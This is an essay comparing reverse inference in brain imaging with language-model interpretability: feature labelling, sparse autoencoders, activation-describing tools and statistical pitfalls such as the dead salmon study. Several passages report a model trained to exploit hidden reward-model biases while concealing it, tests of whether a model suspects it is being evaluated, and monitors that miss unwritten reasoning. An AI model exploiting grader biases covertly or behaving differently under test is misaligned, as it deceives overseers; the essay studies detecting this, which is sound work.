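Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016) write in *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies* that psychologists use conflicting terms, and that nobody can look up whether two papers on "cognitive control" are about the same process. Biologists, by contrast, can cite a protein's entry in a public database, so readers can tell that "DARPP-32" and "protein phosphatase 1 regulatory subunit 1B" are the same molecule. Poldrack and Yarkoni want psychologists to build a cognitive ontology, a formal list of mental processes and the relations among them. Their own attempt at one is the Cognitive Atlas.

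Without such a list, researchers can easily treat the name of a task as the name of a mental process. Poldrack and Yarkoni found more than 1,800 papers whose title or abstract contains the phrase "working memory task". In one such task, the N-back, people watch a series of items and report whether each one matches the item N steps earlier. It appears in 99 abstracts as the "N-back working memory task", although other researchers seriously doubt that it measures working memory. Calling it a "working memory task" adds a theory about what happened in the volunteers' heads to the description of what they did. Neurosynth counts the words in papers, so its labels include this theory as if it were data.

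A task can also engage mental processes other than the one it is named for. When experimenters give people more items to remember, some people start to fail and get upset. A region that becomes more active as the list grows could be responding to the extra memory load or to the frustration, but researchers will probably label it a memory region.

### One region, many functions

A better list would solve only part of the problem, because most regions take part in many kinds of task. In *Neural reuse* (2010), the cognitive scientist Michael Anderson argued that brains routinely put existing circuits to new uses without giving up the old ones. He collected 1,469 imaging experiments from eleven domains, such as vision, language and emotion, and found that a typical cortical region was active in nine of those domains. Reading must depend on such reuse, because people invented writing only about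 5,000 years ago, too recently for a brain region to have evolved for it.

In *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses*, the philosopher Klein discusses a patch of cortex on the underside of the left temporal lobe. Laurent Cohen and colleagues had found that it was more active when people looked at words than at checkerboards, and said its function was to identify the visual forms of words. But Cathy Price and Karl Friston pointed out in 2005 that it is also active when people name pictures or patches of colour, or read Braille.

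Price and Friston concluded that the label was too specific. They wanted one abstract enough to cover every task that activates the region, and proposed "sensorimotor integration", the combining of perception with movement. If a region has only one function at this level of description, then it must be performing that function whenever it is active, and reverse inference becomes valid.

Klein replies that this makes the inference safe by making the conclusion nearly uninformative. Almost all of the cortex combines perception with movement in some sense, so the label can't explain why reading activates this region rather than another, and no theory of reading would conflict with it. Klein compares the region to a piston in a truck with an engine brake. The piston usually drives the truck forward, but when the brake is on, it compresses air and slows the truck. A description that covers both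 jobs would have to be something like "affects the truck's speed", which also applies to everything else under the hood.

Klein prefers to keep the specific labels and attach a context to each:

1. In context C, region R performs function F.
2. Region R is active in a new task.
3. The new task belongs to context C.
4. So region R is performing F in the new task.

This argument is valid, and it resembles Hutzler's proposal to calculate every probability for the task at hand. The third step is difficult because researchers disagree about which tasks belong together. For example, one region responds more to faces than to houses. Nancy Kanwisher's group took this as evidence for a specialised face module. Alumit Ishai's group treated recognising faces and recognising houses as two versions of one process, and concluded from the same contrast only that they make different demands on it.

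Klein thinks brain data can help settle such disagreements. Agatha Lenartowicz and colleagues (2010) tested whether a classifier could tell apart the activity patterns from studies of four supposed components of cognitive control. It could distinguish most of them but did poorly on "task switching", which suggests that task switching may not belong on the list. Even the distinguishable patterns overlapped a good deal, so the result does not justify assigning each component its own region.

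### The amygdala and fear

The amygdala, a small structure deep in each temporal lobe, has the best-known emotional label of any brain region, "fear", and good evidence supported it. Rats with a damaged amygdala have trouble learning to freeze at a sound that predicts a shock. A patient known as S.M., who lost the amygdala on both sides to a rare disease, struggled to recognise fear in faces and showed little fear of snakes or horror films. In brain imaging studies, seeing frightened faces activated the amygdala more than seeing neutral faces did.

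These experiments all used something frightening, so they could not show what else activates the amygdala. Later imaging studies found that it also responds to happy faces, pleasant pictures and things that are merely new. Joseph LeDoux, whose experiments on rats did much to establish the link with fear, came to regret using that word. He now argues that the experiments measured how animals detect and respond to threats, which is not the same as the conscious feeling of being afraid. (Some critics similarly propose that the "emotion" vectors in language models track situations rather than emotions.) In 2013 Justin Feinstein and colleagues asked S.M. and two other patients with the same damage to inhale air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide, which produces a feeling of suffocation. All three panicked, so people can feel fear without an amygdala.

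In *The brain basis of emotion* (2012), Kristen Lindquist and colleagues pooled imaging studies of fear, anger, disgust, sadness and happiness to test whether any emotion has its own brain region. They compared two theories. On the "locationist" theory, each emotion consistently activates a particular region that other emotions do not. On the "constructionist" theory, the brain produces all emotions from the same general-purpose networks. They found little evidence for the locationist theory. Studies of fear reported activity in the amygdala, but so did studies of other emotions. Lindquist's team suggested that the amygdala helps signal that something in the surroundings matters to the person.

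Katherine Vytal and Stephan Hamann had drawn a different conclusion from a similar literature. Their 2010 meta-analysis found consistent and distinguishable activity for each of the same five emotions, including activity in the amygdala for fear. The philosopher Andrea Scarantino objected to the choice of theories, arguing that a region can be specialised without a one-to-one match with an emotion. This is close to Klein's point, since the amygdala might contribute something specific to fear when working with one set of regions and something else when working with another.

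A 2015 study by Tor Wager and colleagues supports a position between the two theories. They trained a statistical model on activity across the whole brain from 148 studies, and it identified which of the five emotions a study was about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. No single region carried this information, so a pattern across many regions may support a reverse inference that amygdala activity alone doesn't. However, the model was trained to predict the emotion named by the researchers who ran each study, so if a "fear" study had only startled its volunteers, the model would have learned to label the startle response as fear.

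### How a feature gets its label automatically

An autoencoder with millions of features leaves researchers with far too many to label by hand, so a language model does most of the work. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on a large collection of text and save the passages on which the feature is most active.
2. Show these passages to a second language model, with the most active words marked, and ask what they have in common. Its answer becomes the label.
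3. Score the label by how well it predicts the feature's activity on passages that the second model has not seen.

OpenAI popularised this method in 2023, when it used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. GPT-4 then used each description to predict how active the neuron would be on each word of a new passage, and the description's score measured how closely the predictions followed the real activity. In another method, which needs less compute, a judge receives the description and a mixture of passages and tries to identify which ones activate the feature.

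EleutherAI's *Generating text using NL to simulate activations* describes a more demanding test. A language model reads the labels and simulates the activity of every feature, and researchers put the simulated activations back into the original model. If the labels captured everything about the features, this would not change the model's behaviour much. One obstacle is that autoencoders cannot reproduce the activations perfectly even with the real feature values, so they would cause some of the change in behaviour even if the labels were perfect.

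Labelling a feature resembles labelling a brain region from the tasks that activate it, except that the describer can use any English phrase instead of a term from an agreed list. "Fraud" may be too narrow for a feature that also responds to ordinary contracts, while "business documents" may be too vague to be useful. Price and Friston faced the same difficulty in choosing a label.

### What the strongest examples leave out

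The first step selects the passages that activate a feature most strongly. Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 passages, strongly on 500 about fraud and weakly on 9,500 about ordinary contracts. The describer sees the 20 strongest, all about fraud, and writes "fraud". If the scoring also relies on strong examples, the label gets a nearly perfect score. But when the feature is active on a new passage from a similar collection, the probability that the passage is about fraud is only 5 per cent.

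Reverse inference requires the probability of fraud when the feature is active. The top examples give the probability of fraud when the feature is extremely active, which can be much higher. They also give no information about fraud passages on which the feature is inactive. Researchers can reduce the first problem by also showing the describer examples that activate the feature weakly, or by counting the feature as active only above a high threshold. If they set a threshold, anyone who uses the label must use the same one.

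In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata gives real examples of labels that broaden in this way. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Another responds most strongly to Donald Trump and more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him.

The choice of text can mislead as much as the choice of threshold. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues examined neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. The sentences that most strongly activated a given neuron often shared an obvious theme in one collection of text and a different, equally convincing theme in another. Each collection covered only a narrow part of English, so its top sentences tended to resemble one another for reasons that had little to do with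 the neuron. The amygdala got its label in a similar way, from experiments that used mostly frightening stimuli.

Two years later, Jing Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's neuron descriptions in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They first checked whether each neuron was active on every text that mentions the concept in its description, and on no others. They then altered the neuron's activity to see whether this changed how the model handled the concept. Even the descriptions with the highest GPT-4 confidence scores had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concepts described.

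Descriptions of what activates a feature can also leave out what the feature does. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that labels written from activating texts often failed to predict how steering with the feature would change the model's output. They got better descriptions by also considering which words the feature made more likely. Cammarata found the same problem with the Titanic neuron. Some of its activity looked unrelated to ships because the labelling tool used only the preceding text, but the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

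Cammarata recalls that OpenAI's 2023 project found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In preliminary audits of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Cammarata considers these figures rough, since they depend on how much weak activity is included and what counts as a single function.

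Even if the estimates are accurate, they help less with psychological labels than with labels like "Titanic". A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other ships is easy to understand, and few conclusions depend on which ship it is responding to. A neuron that responded strongly to fear and weakly to danger, surprise and illness might also count as having one main function and some related ones, but a researcher would have to rule out danger and surprise before concluding anything about fear. A sensible label also doesn't prove that a network has learned anything, since the same procedure can find interpretable features in networks with random weights.

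### Features that split or disappear

A sparse autoencoder's features depend partly on how researchers trained it, including how many features they allowed it to have, whereas the amygdala exists whether or not anyone scans it. Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders of different sizes on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The smallest, with about a million features, had one feature for San Francisco. The next had two, and the largest had eleven, each for a more specific aspect of the city, a pattern researchers call feature splitting.

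Splitting a feature changes the evidence its label provides. If a large autoencoder divides a "deception" feature into one for financial fraud, one for spies and one for unfaithful husbands, each new feature will probably be more selective but miss more cases of deception. Similarly, Poldrack's Bayes factor for Broca's area rose as the cube got smaller. A Bayes factor for "the deception feature" therefore applies only to one feature in one autoencoder, and anyone who trains a larger autoencoder has to measure it again.

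A general feature can also fail to activate on cases that a more specific feature covers. David Chanin and colleagues found this in *A is for Absorption* (2024) with features that seemed to mark the first letter of a word. A feature for words beginning with S might be active on nearly all of them but inactive on "short", because a separate feature for that word had absorbed the information. The general feature's top examples would all begin with S, so they wouldn't reveal the gap. A general deception feature might similarly miss a kind of deception that has its own feature, which would matter more than missing a word.

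Features can change even when the autoencoder's size stays the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same model and the same text, changing only the random starting values. In one comparison, with about 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features appeared in both versions. Some training methods gave more stable results than others. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a set of features should be treated as a useful way to divide up a model's activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

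Patrick Leask and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They trained a second autoencoder on the features of the first and found that many could be broken down further, which shouldn't be possible if features were the basic units of a model's processing. A feature for Einstein, for example, combined features for scientists, Germany and famous people.

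A feature that appears in only one of two autoencoders trained on the same activations can still be useful, because its direction may predict something about the text. But a feature labelled "resentment" is weak evidence that resentment is a natural unit inside the model, because training the autoencoder again might divide the same activations into "complaints about work" and "family quarrels". A result that holds across several autoencoders deserves more trust.

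Cammarata suggests avoiding the problem by studying the network's own neurons, which stay the same however often researchers retrain their tools. This works only if neurons are as easy to interpret as the essay claims, and neurons can also split. Cammarata found that a small image model might have one neuron for cars where a larger one had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

### Turning activations into sentences

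Newer tools skip the list of features and describe an activation directly in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one for several of Anthropic's Claude models. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study:

1. The *describer* receives the activations for one token and writes a few short paragraphs about them.
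2. The *reconstructor* reads only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the original activations.
3. Training rewards the describer when the reconstruction is close to the original, and teaches the reconstructor to do better.

The describer starts as a copy of Claude, which has never read raw activations as input, so at first it writes nonsense. The team first showed passages of text to Claude Opus 4.5 and asked what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They then trained the describer to produce these guesses from the corresponding activations. After further training, the finished tools accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

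The descriptions can be useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka, and the descriptions referred to Russian even before that word appeared. Changing "vodka" to "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply. This pattern led the team to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. This is an example of what Calzavarini and Cevolani call weak reverse inference, because the team used the descriptions to form a hypothesis and then confirmed it by searching the training data.

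The descriptions also contain a lot of false detail. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme are more often true than claims about names or quotations. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64 per cent of the Opus 4.6 tool's claims about themes were true, compared with 28 per cent for named entities and 24 per cent for details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens, because these are more likely to be true. But neighbouring tokens share most of their context and have the same describer, so the repeated claims are not independent evidence.

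These checks work because anyone can compare a claim about a passage with the passage itself. A claim that the model suspects a trick or wants a reward can't be checked this way, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their accuracy results don't cover such claims.

### Where the content of a description comes from

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested whether good reconstruction guarantees an accurate description, given that the reconstructor works only from the description. It used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and changed the guesses used to start the training. In one version, every guess ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Training removed the sentence within 100 steps, because it took up space and carried no information about the activations. In another version, Claude was told to make every statement in the guesses false.

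| Starting guesses | Variance explained after training | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 68% | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The tool that started from falsehoods reconstructed the activations almost as well as the ordinary one, although more than 99 per cent of its claims were implausible. This is probably partly because even the false guesses usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and that word provides much of the information needed for reconstruction. A tool trained only on the paragraph about the last word still explained 67 per cent of the variance. The false claims may also have varied with the text in a regular way, so the reconstructor could learn to use them as a code.

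Qwen2.5-7B is small and dated, and Anthropic's tool produces far more accurate claims. But Anthropic's tool also explains less of the variance (61 per cent), so in both cases reconstruction is a poor measure of whether the claims are true.

A description can also be true without revealing anything about the activations. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines two earlier kinds of activation reader. In the usual test, the reader is given activations from a text about, say, a country and has to name the country's currency. Li and colleagues put the same questions to an ordinary copy of the model that was given the text but no activations.

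| What the answering model received | Correct, Llama 3 | Correct, Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Activations for all tokens, after training to read them | 64% | 61% |
| Activations for one token, without such training | 38% | 27% |
| The text alone | 64% | 68% |

Answers based on the text alone matched or beat both readers' answers, so a high score on this test doesn't show that a reader detects anything inside the model that isn't obvious from its input. Li and colleagues also trained a model to recover the original text from the activations, and answers based on the recovered text were often about as good as the readers'. An activation reader might therefore reconstruct the text and answer from its own general knowledge.

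A test can separate these possibilities only if it uses questions that the model under study can answer and the reader can't. When Li and colleagues ran controlled tests of this kind, the descriptions often reflected information stored in the reader rather than in the model it was supposed to describe. The equivalent in brain imaging would be a researcher who sees which pictures a volunteer is looking at, guesses how most people would feel, and reports the guess as a finding from the scan.

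This test is harder to apply to Anthropic's tool, because the describer starts as a copy of the model, with the same knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. According to the documents, the systems that grade AI answers have 52 hidden biases, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. The model had learned to exploit many of these biases without disclosing it. An AI investigator using the tool could discover this without access to the training data, and some of the tool's descriptions mentioned the Oxford study.

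However, the describer also had knowledge of the Oxford study in its own weights, so it might have recognised a recipe with unnecessary chocolate and supplied the explanation itself. That possibility matters a good deal to an investigator who wants to know whether the model was thinking about the biases while it wrote the recipe, but hardly at all to one who wants to know what the model has learned, since the knowledge came from the model in either case. Repeating the test with a describer that had never seen the invented study would help to show whether the explanation came from the activations or from the describer.

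Some evidence suggests that the descriptions depend on the activations. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", the description of the preceding line break already mentioned rabbits. The team changed the rabbits in the description to mice, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the two results to steer the model. The new line usually ended in "mouse" or "house", although the steering worked only about half the time and sometimes produced garbled verse. At least some words in a description therefore correspond to directions that affect what the model writes.

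The team also used the tool to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. Descriptions of such suspicion appeared more often in safety tests than in ordinary use, and less often when the team made the tests more realistic. The tool flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing tests. The tool had correctly identified testing as the topic, but this gave no reason to think the model believed it was being tested.

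Simpler tools are less likely to introduce made-up details. The Jacobian lens, another Anthropic method, uses a fixed linear calculation to produce a list of words from the activations at a given layer, without a describer that could embellish it. The lists can still be noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved version that discards the noisiest data used to build the lens and filters out spurious words. Researchers also have to do more interpretation when they start from a list of words, which brings back the problem of choosing a label.

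Anthropic increasingly needs tools that read activations. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explains that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only the written text may miss more. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Lindsey adds that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A description of what the model was thinking is a state claim, which nobody can check against the passage the model was reading.

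## Results that come from the analysis and not from the system

Every reverse inference starts from a report that some region or feature was active, and sometimes the report is wrong. The apparent activity may come from chance, from how the researcher chose what to measure, or from a statistical method with false assumptions. Neuroscientists argued publicly about such errors between 2009 and 2020, and researchers who study language models have since encountered similar ones. Language model researchers can also build a network that certainly lacks the property being inferred and analyse it in the same way, a check that is mostly unavailable to neuroscientists.

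### The dead salmon

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. Using an analysis that was common at the time, they found that 16 of the 8,064 voxels they tested were significantly more active while the photographs were shown than during rest.

The salmon's apparent response to the photographs came from the number of tests. At a threshold of p < 0.001, about one test in 1,000 comes out positive when there is nothing to find, so 8,064 tests should produce about eight false positives. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* notes that early studies commonly used this threshold, and that a typical experiment may involve more than 100,000 tests. Up to 100 voxels could then pass by chance.

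The remedy is to make the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows. When Bennett's team did this, no voxel in the salmon passed. But a survey by Joshua Carp, summarised in *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies*, found that 41 per cent of 241 studies published between 2007 and 2012 reported no formal correction.

### Choosing voxels and measuring them with the same data

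Edward Vul and colleagues described a different error in 2009. Studies of emotion and personality were reporting correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and questionnaire scores. These seemed too high because scan and questionnaire results vary when the measurements are repeated. Vul's group calculated from typical reliabilities that even a perfect underlying relationship should produce a correlation of only about 0.75. They cited, among other examples, Eisenberger and Lieberman's 2003 study of social exclusion, which reported a correlation of 0.88 between cingulate activity and distress.

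Vul's group surveyed researchers about how they had calculated correlations between brain activity and questionnaire scores in 55 papers. More than half said they had correlated every voxel's activity with the scores, kept the voxels that passed a threshold, and reported the average correlation among those.

Averaging the positive correlations of only those voxels that pass a significance threshold guarantees a high number. With 16 volunteers, a voxel passes p < 0.001 only if its correlation, positive or negative, is at least 0.74. If no voxel has any real relationship with the questionnaire, about 100 in 100,000 will still pass, and a researcher who averages the positive ones will report a correlation above 0.74. Correcting for the number of tests lets fewer false voxels through, but the stricter threshold exaggerates the correlations of the remaining voxels even more.

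The solution is to choose the voxels with one set of data and measure the correlation in another. Lieberman and two colleagues replied that the search across the brain was itself the test, and that the correlations only described its results. This may support the claim that a relationship exists, but not the claim about its size, which matters for reverse inference because the Bayes factor depends on it.

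### Cluster failure

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest correction for multiple tests, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* explains that this is too strict for brain images because it treats some 50,000 voxels as independent, although neighbouring voxels tend to rise and fall together. The correction therefore misses real effects, so most researchers tested clusters instead. They kept every voxel that passed a lenient first threshold, then checked whether any group of adjacent voxels among those was larger than chance would produce. That test depends on assumptions about how far noise spreads through the image.

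Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested cluster-based inference on scans of people resting without a task. They invented task timings, formed random groups of people and ran about 3 million group analyses, many of them with the three main software packages. Any "activation" they found had to be false. If the method worked, 5 per cent of the analyses would contain at least one false cluster. With a first threshold of p = 0.01, the figure was often 50 per cent or more. With p = 0.001, it was much lower, though usually still above 5 per cent.

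The software assumed that the similarity between voxels falls off with distance along a bell-shaped curve, and that images are equally smooth everywhere. Neither assumption holds for real scans, and a permutation test avoids both. To compare two groups, a researcher shuffles people between them thousands of times, records the largest cluster each time, and checks whether the real cluster is larger than 95 per cent of the recorded ones. This gave the correct error rate for two groups, but the equivalent test for single groups sometimes failed. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) traced the failures to artefacts from sources such as breathing and heartbeat. Cleaning the data and testing for effects in both directions brought the error rate down to 5 per cent.

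Press coverage went much further than the paper. Neuroskeptic (2016), in *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream*, quotes Wired's headline, "Bug in fMRI software calls 15 years of research into question". Many commenters repeated a false-positive figure of 70 per cent, but *Are fMRI data analysis methods reliable*, from BrainFacts, says that few studies use the settings that produced it and that 10 to 20 per cent was more typical of common tests. The 70 per cent figure is also the chance of finding at least one false cluster, not the share of reported clusters that are false.

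The paper had encouraged the alarm by implying that the problem affected all 40,000 published fMRI studies. Nichols publicly regretted this number and, in posts including NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), roughly estimated that 15,000 papers had used corrected cluster tests, about 3,500 of them with the worst threshold. The journal first refused to print a correction, on the grounds that it concerned interpretation and not fact, but later agreed. Nichols also estimated that 13,000 papers had made no correction for multiple tests at all, which is the problem shown by the dead salmon study.

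False activations also weaken other researchers' inferences from the literature. Suppose a region is truly active in 20 per cent of fear studies and 5 per cent of others, which gives a Bayes factor of 4. If one in ten of the remaining studies in each group reports the region by mistake, the rates become 28 and 14.5 per cent, and the factor falls to 1.9. Some regions will be affected more than others. In Eklund's two-group analyses, large false clusters were especially common in the posterior cingulate, one of the regions from which Greene's group had inferred emotion.

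### Seventy teams and one dataset

Researchers also must make many choices before they run a test. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people making risky decisions. Each team had up to 100 days to test nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions. The teams used their usual methods and answered yes or no to each hypothesis.

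No two teams analysed the data in the same way. For one hypothesis, 84 per cent of teams reported a significant result, and for three others only about 6 per cent did. For the remaining five, the figure was between 21 and 37 per cent. On average, 20 per cent of teams disagreed with the majority, out of a possible maximum of 50 per cent. For each hypothesis, at least four teams found a significant result, so a researcher who hoped to confirm any of the nine could have found a respectable analysis that supported it.

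Many of the teams that disagreed had similar brain maps before they applied their thresholds. Teams with smoother maps, in which neighbouring voxels were more alike, reported support for the hypotheses more often. Some differences came from mistakes. For two hypotheses, seven teams had maps that showed the opposite pattern to most of the others, and four of those teams had failed to separate the brain's response to possible winnings from its response to doing the task at all.

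This kind of flexibility can bias a Bayes factor upwards. A researcher who expects fear to activate the amygdala may try several analyses until one shows activation there, whereas nobody tries as hard to find amygdala activation in a study of arithmetic. The literature will then overstate how selective the amygdala is for fear.

Preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before they see the data, prevents this kind of searching. It would not have made the 70 teams agree, since each could have registered a different plan. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues therefore recommend "multiverse analysis", in which researchers run many reasonable analyses and report all the results. They also recommend sharing complete maps. When they combined the teams' maps, they found support for four hypotheses, three of which most teams had rejected.

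Later researchers have worked on both proposals. In *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025) released results from 24 typical analyses of data from 1,080 people, and they write that the root causes of the variation are still an open question. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* develops ways to combine results from different analyses of the same data, assuming that every analysis is correct. The four teams with faulty models show that this assumption can fail, and combining analyses that share a mistake would not remove the mistake.

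### A random network and 300 film reviews

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a version of the salmon experiment for a language model. The team used BERT's architecture with random weights, so the network had learned nothing. They gave it 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged the activations over each sentence, and looked in those averages for signs of whether the review was positive or negative.

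They first found the main directions along which the activations varied at each layer and tested each direction for a correlation with sentiment. Some correlations were significant at p < 0.05. As with the salmon, the team deliberately did not correct for the number of tests, and none of these correlations remain significant after correction.

They also trained a probe, which predicted the sentiment of new sentences better than chance. A probe can do this even when the network's weights are untrained. A random network still assigns each word a fixed set of numbers, so "dreadful" enters the network in the same form every time, and the random layers scramble this information without erasing it. The probe can learn which scrambled words go with bad reviews, and so extract sentiment that was already present in the text.

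Comparing the probe with guessing therefore sets too low a standard. The team proposes comparing it with probes trained on random networks:

1. Train a probe on the real network and record its accuracy.
2. Give the network random weights, train a new probe and record its accuracy. Repeat this B times.
3. Count the random networks that did at least as well as the real one, add 1, and divide by B + 1. The result is a p-value.

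With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Even 20 are enough to get below 0.05. The team tried the test on three properties:

| Property | Model | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | Better at every layer | Not significantly better at any layer |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Better at every layer | Better only at the middle layers |
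| Map coordinates of places | Pythia-160m | Better at every layer | Clearly better by the final layers |

For the map coordinates, the team kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in latitude and longitude, so most of what a probe finds in later layers was already in the word vectors.

BERT may still represent sentiment despite this result. Its lead over the random networks grew in the later layers, and a test with more than 1,000 sentences might have detected it. A task that a probe can't solve from the words alone would be more informative. The vignettes in AIPsy-Affect come closer to this than film reviews do, because they convey an emotion without naming it.

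### Four ways to go wrong

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four kinds of failure, all of which have counterparts in brain imaging:

- **Estimation error.** The result would change with a different sample, random seed or correction. The salmon is an example.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly, as when a researcher looks for one word to describe a region with many functions.
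- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well.
- **Mismatch between measurement and claim.** A researcher shows that a probe can read sentiment from the activations and concludes that the network computes sentiment.

Standard statistics deals with estimation error, and random networks expose many mismatches. The paper treats non-identifiability as the deepest of the four problems, because even experiments that alter a network can fail to rule out rival causal explanations. Reverse inference from a topic to a state is a mismatch, so neither a larger sample nor a stricter correction can fix it.

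### Labels for features of random networks

Automatic labels fail a similar test. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on normal and randomised versions of Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to about 7 billion weights. They then had a language model label 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels in the usual way.

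In the larger models, the labels scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. Heap and colleagues tested a control in which each word received new random numbers every time it appeared. Scores then fell almost to chance, which suggests that the random networks had done well because each word received the same numbers every time.

One feature from a fully randomised network responded to the letters "Stark" in Starkville, the company name Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The labelling model produced the label "nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". A reader who saw only this label might wrongly think the network had a concept of authority.

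However, most of the random networks' features responded to only one word or a few, at every layer. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these features still had accurate labels. The usual score doesn't measure this difference, so Heap and colleagues recommend measuring it separately.

Other studies have found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Trenton Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that label scores separated the two in a one-layer model. Heap and colleagues found the same tendency in their smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Adam Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that chess differs from language, where a rare word often corresponds to a rare concept.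 They claim only that a high average score is not enough to show that an autoencoder has learned something from a trained model.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. One version fixed the features' directions at random values, another fixed the patterns to which the features respond, and a third let the directions move only a short way from their random starting points. These restricted autoencoders scored nearly as well as ordinary ones on label quality (0.87 against 0.90) and on probing with a few features (0.69 against 0.72).

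The directions in the third version start out random but can then move, as long as they keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. A direction that starts at right angles to a real feature can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. So good scores for this version don't show that random directions are as useful as learned ones.

A second experiment avoids this problem. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and tested four types of autoencoder. All four reproduced about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. If real models are similar, an autoencoder is likely to miss a feature for a rare state such as deceiving a user.

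### How many analyses a feature study allows

A study that claims to find a deception feature involves at least as many choices as an fMRI study. Consider a model with 26 layers:

| Choice | Examples | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Any from first to last | 26 |
| Token position | Last token, average over the answer, or highest value anywhere | 3 |
| Contrast set | Honest answers, mistakes, fiction about liars, or neutral text | 4 |
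| Threshold for "active" | Any activity, moderate or strong | 3 |
| Size of autoencoder | Small, medium or large | 3 |

These options allow 2,808 analyses before the researcher has chosen a feature, and an autoencoder may have 131,072 features. If each feature had a 50% chance of being active on any given text, about two of them would sort 16 texts perfectly into honest and deceptive by chance. On 16 new texts, the same features would get about eight right. Reporting the score from the first 16 texts would repeat the error that Vul's group found.

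Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probes on 113 classification tasks. They warn that anyone who tries many autoencoders and picks the one with the best test score could wrongly conclude that autoencoders beat simpler methods. To avoid this in their main comparison, they chose a method for each task using separate validation data and only then looked at its test score. Under this procedure, probes built on autoencoder features gave no consistent advantage.

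A researcher could explore freely on one collection of texts, then fix in advance the layer, token position, contrast set, feature, threshold and comparison networks, and write them down along with what result would count as failure. The researcher would then run the analysis once on new texts, preferably from a different source, because texts written to the same template may share an accidental clue.

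Computing power also makes it practical to run all 2,808 analyses and report how the results vary. But finding a deception feature in 90 per cent of them does not make it 90 per cent likely to be real, because analyses that use the same contrast set share its flaws.

### What cheap data and null models can do

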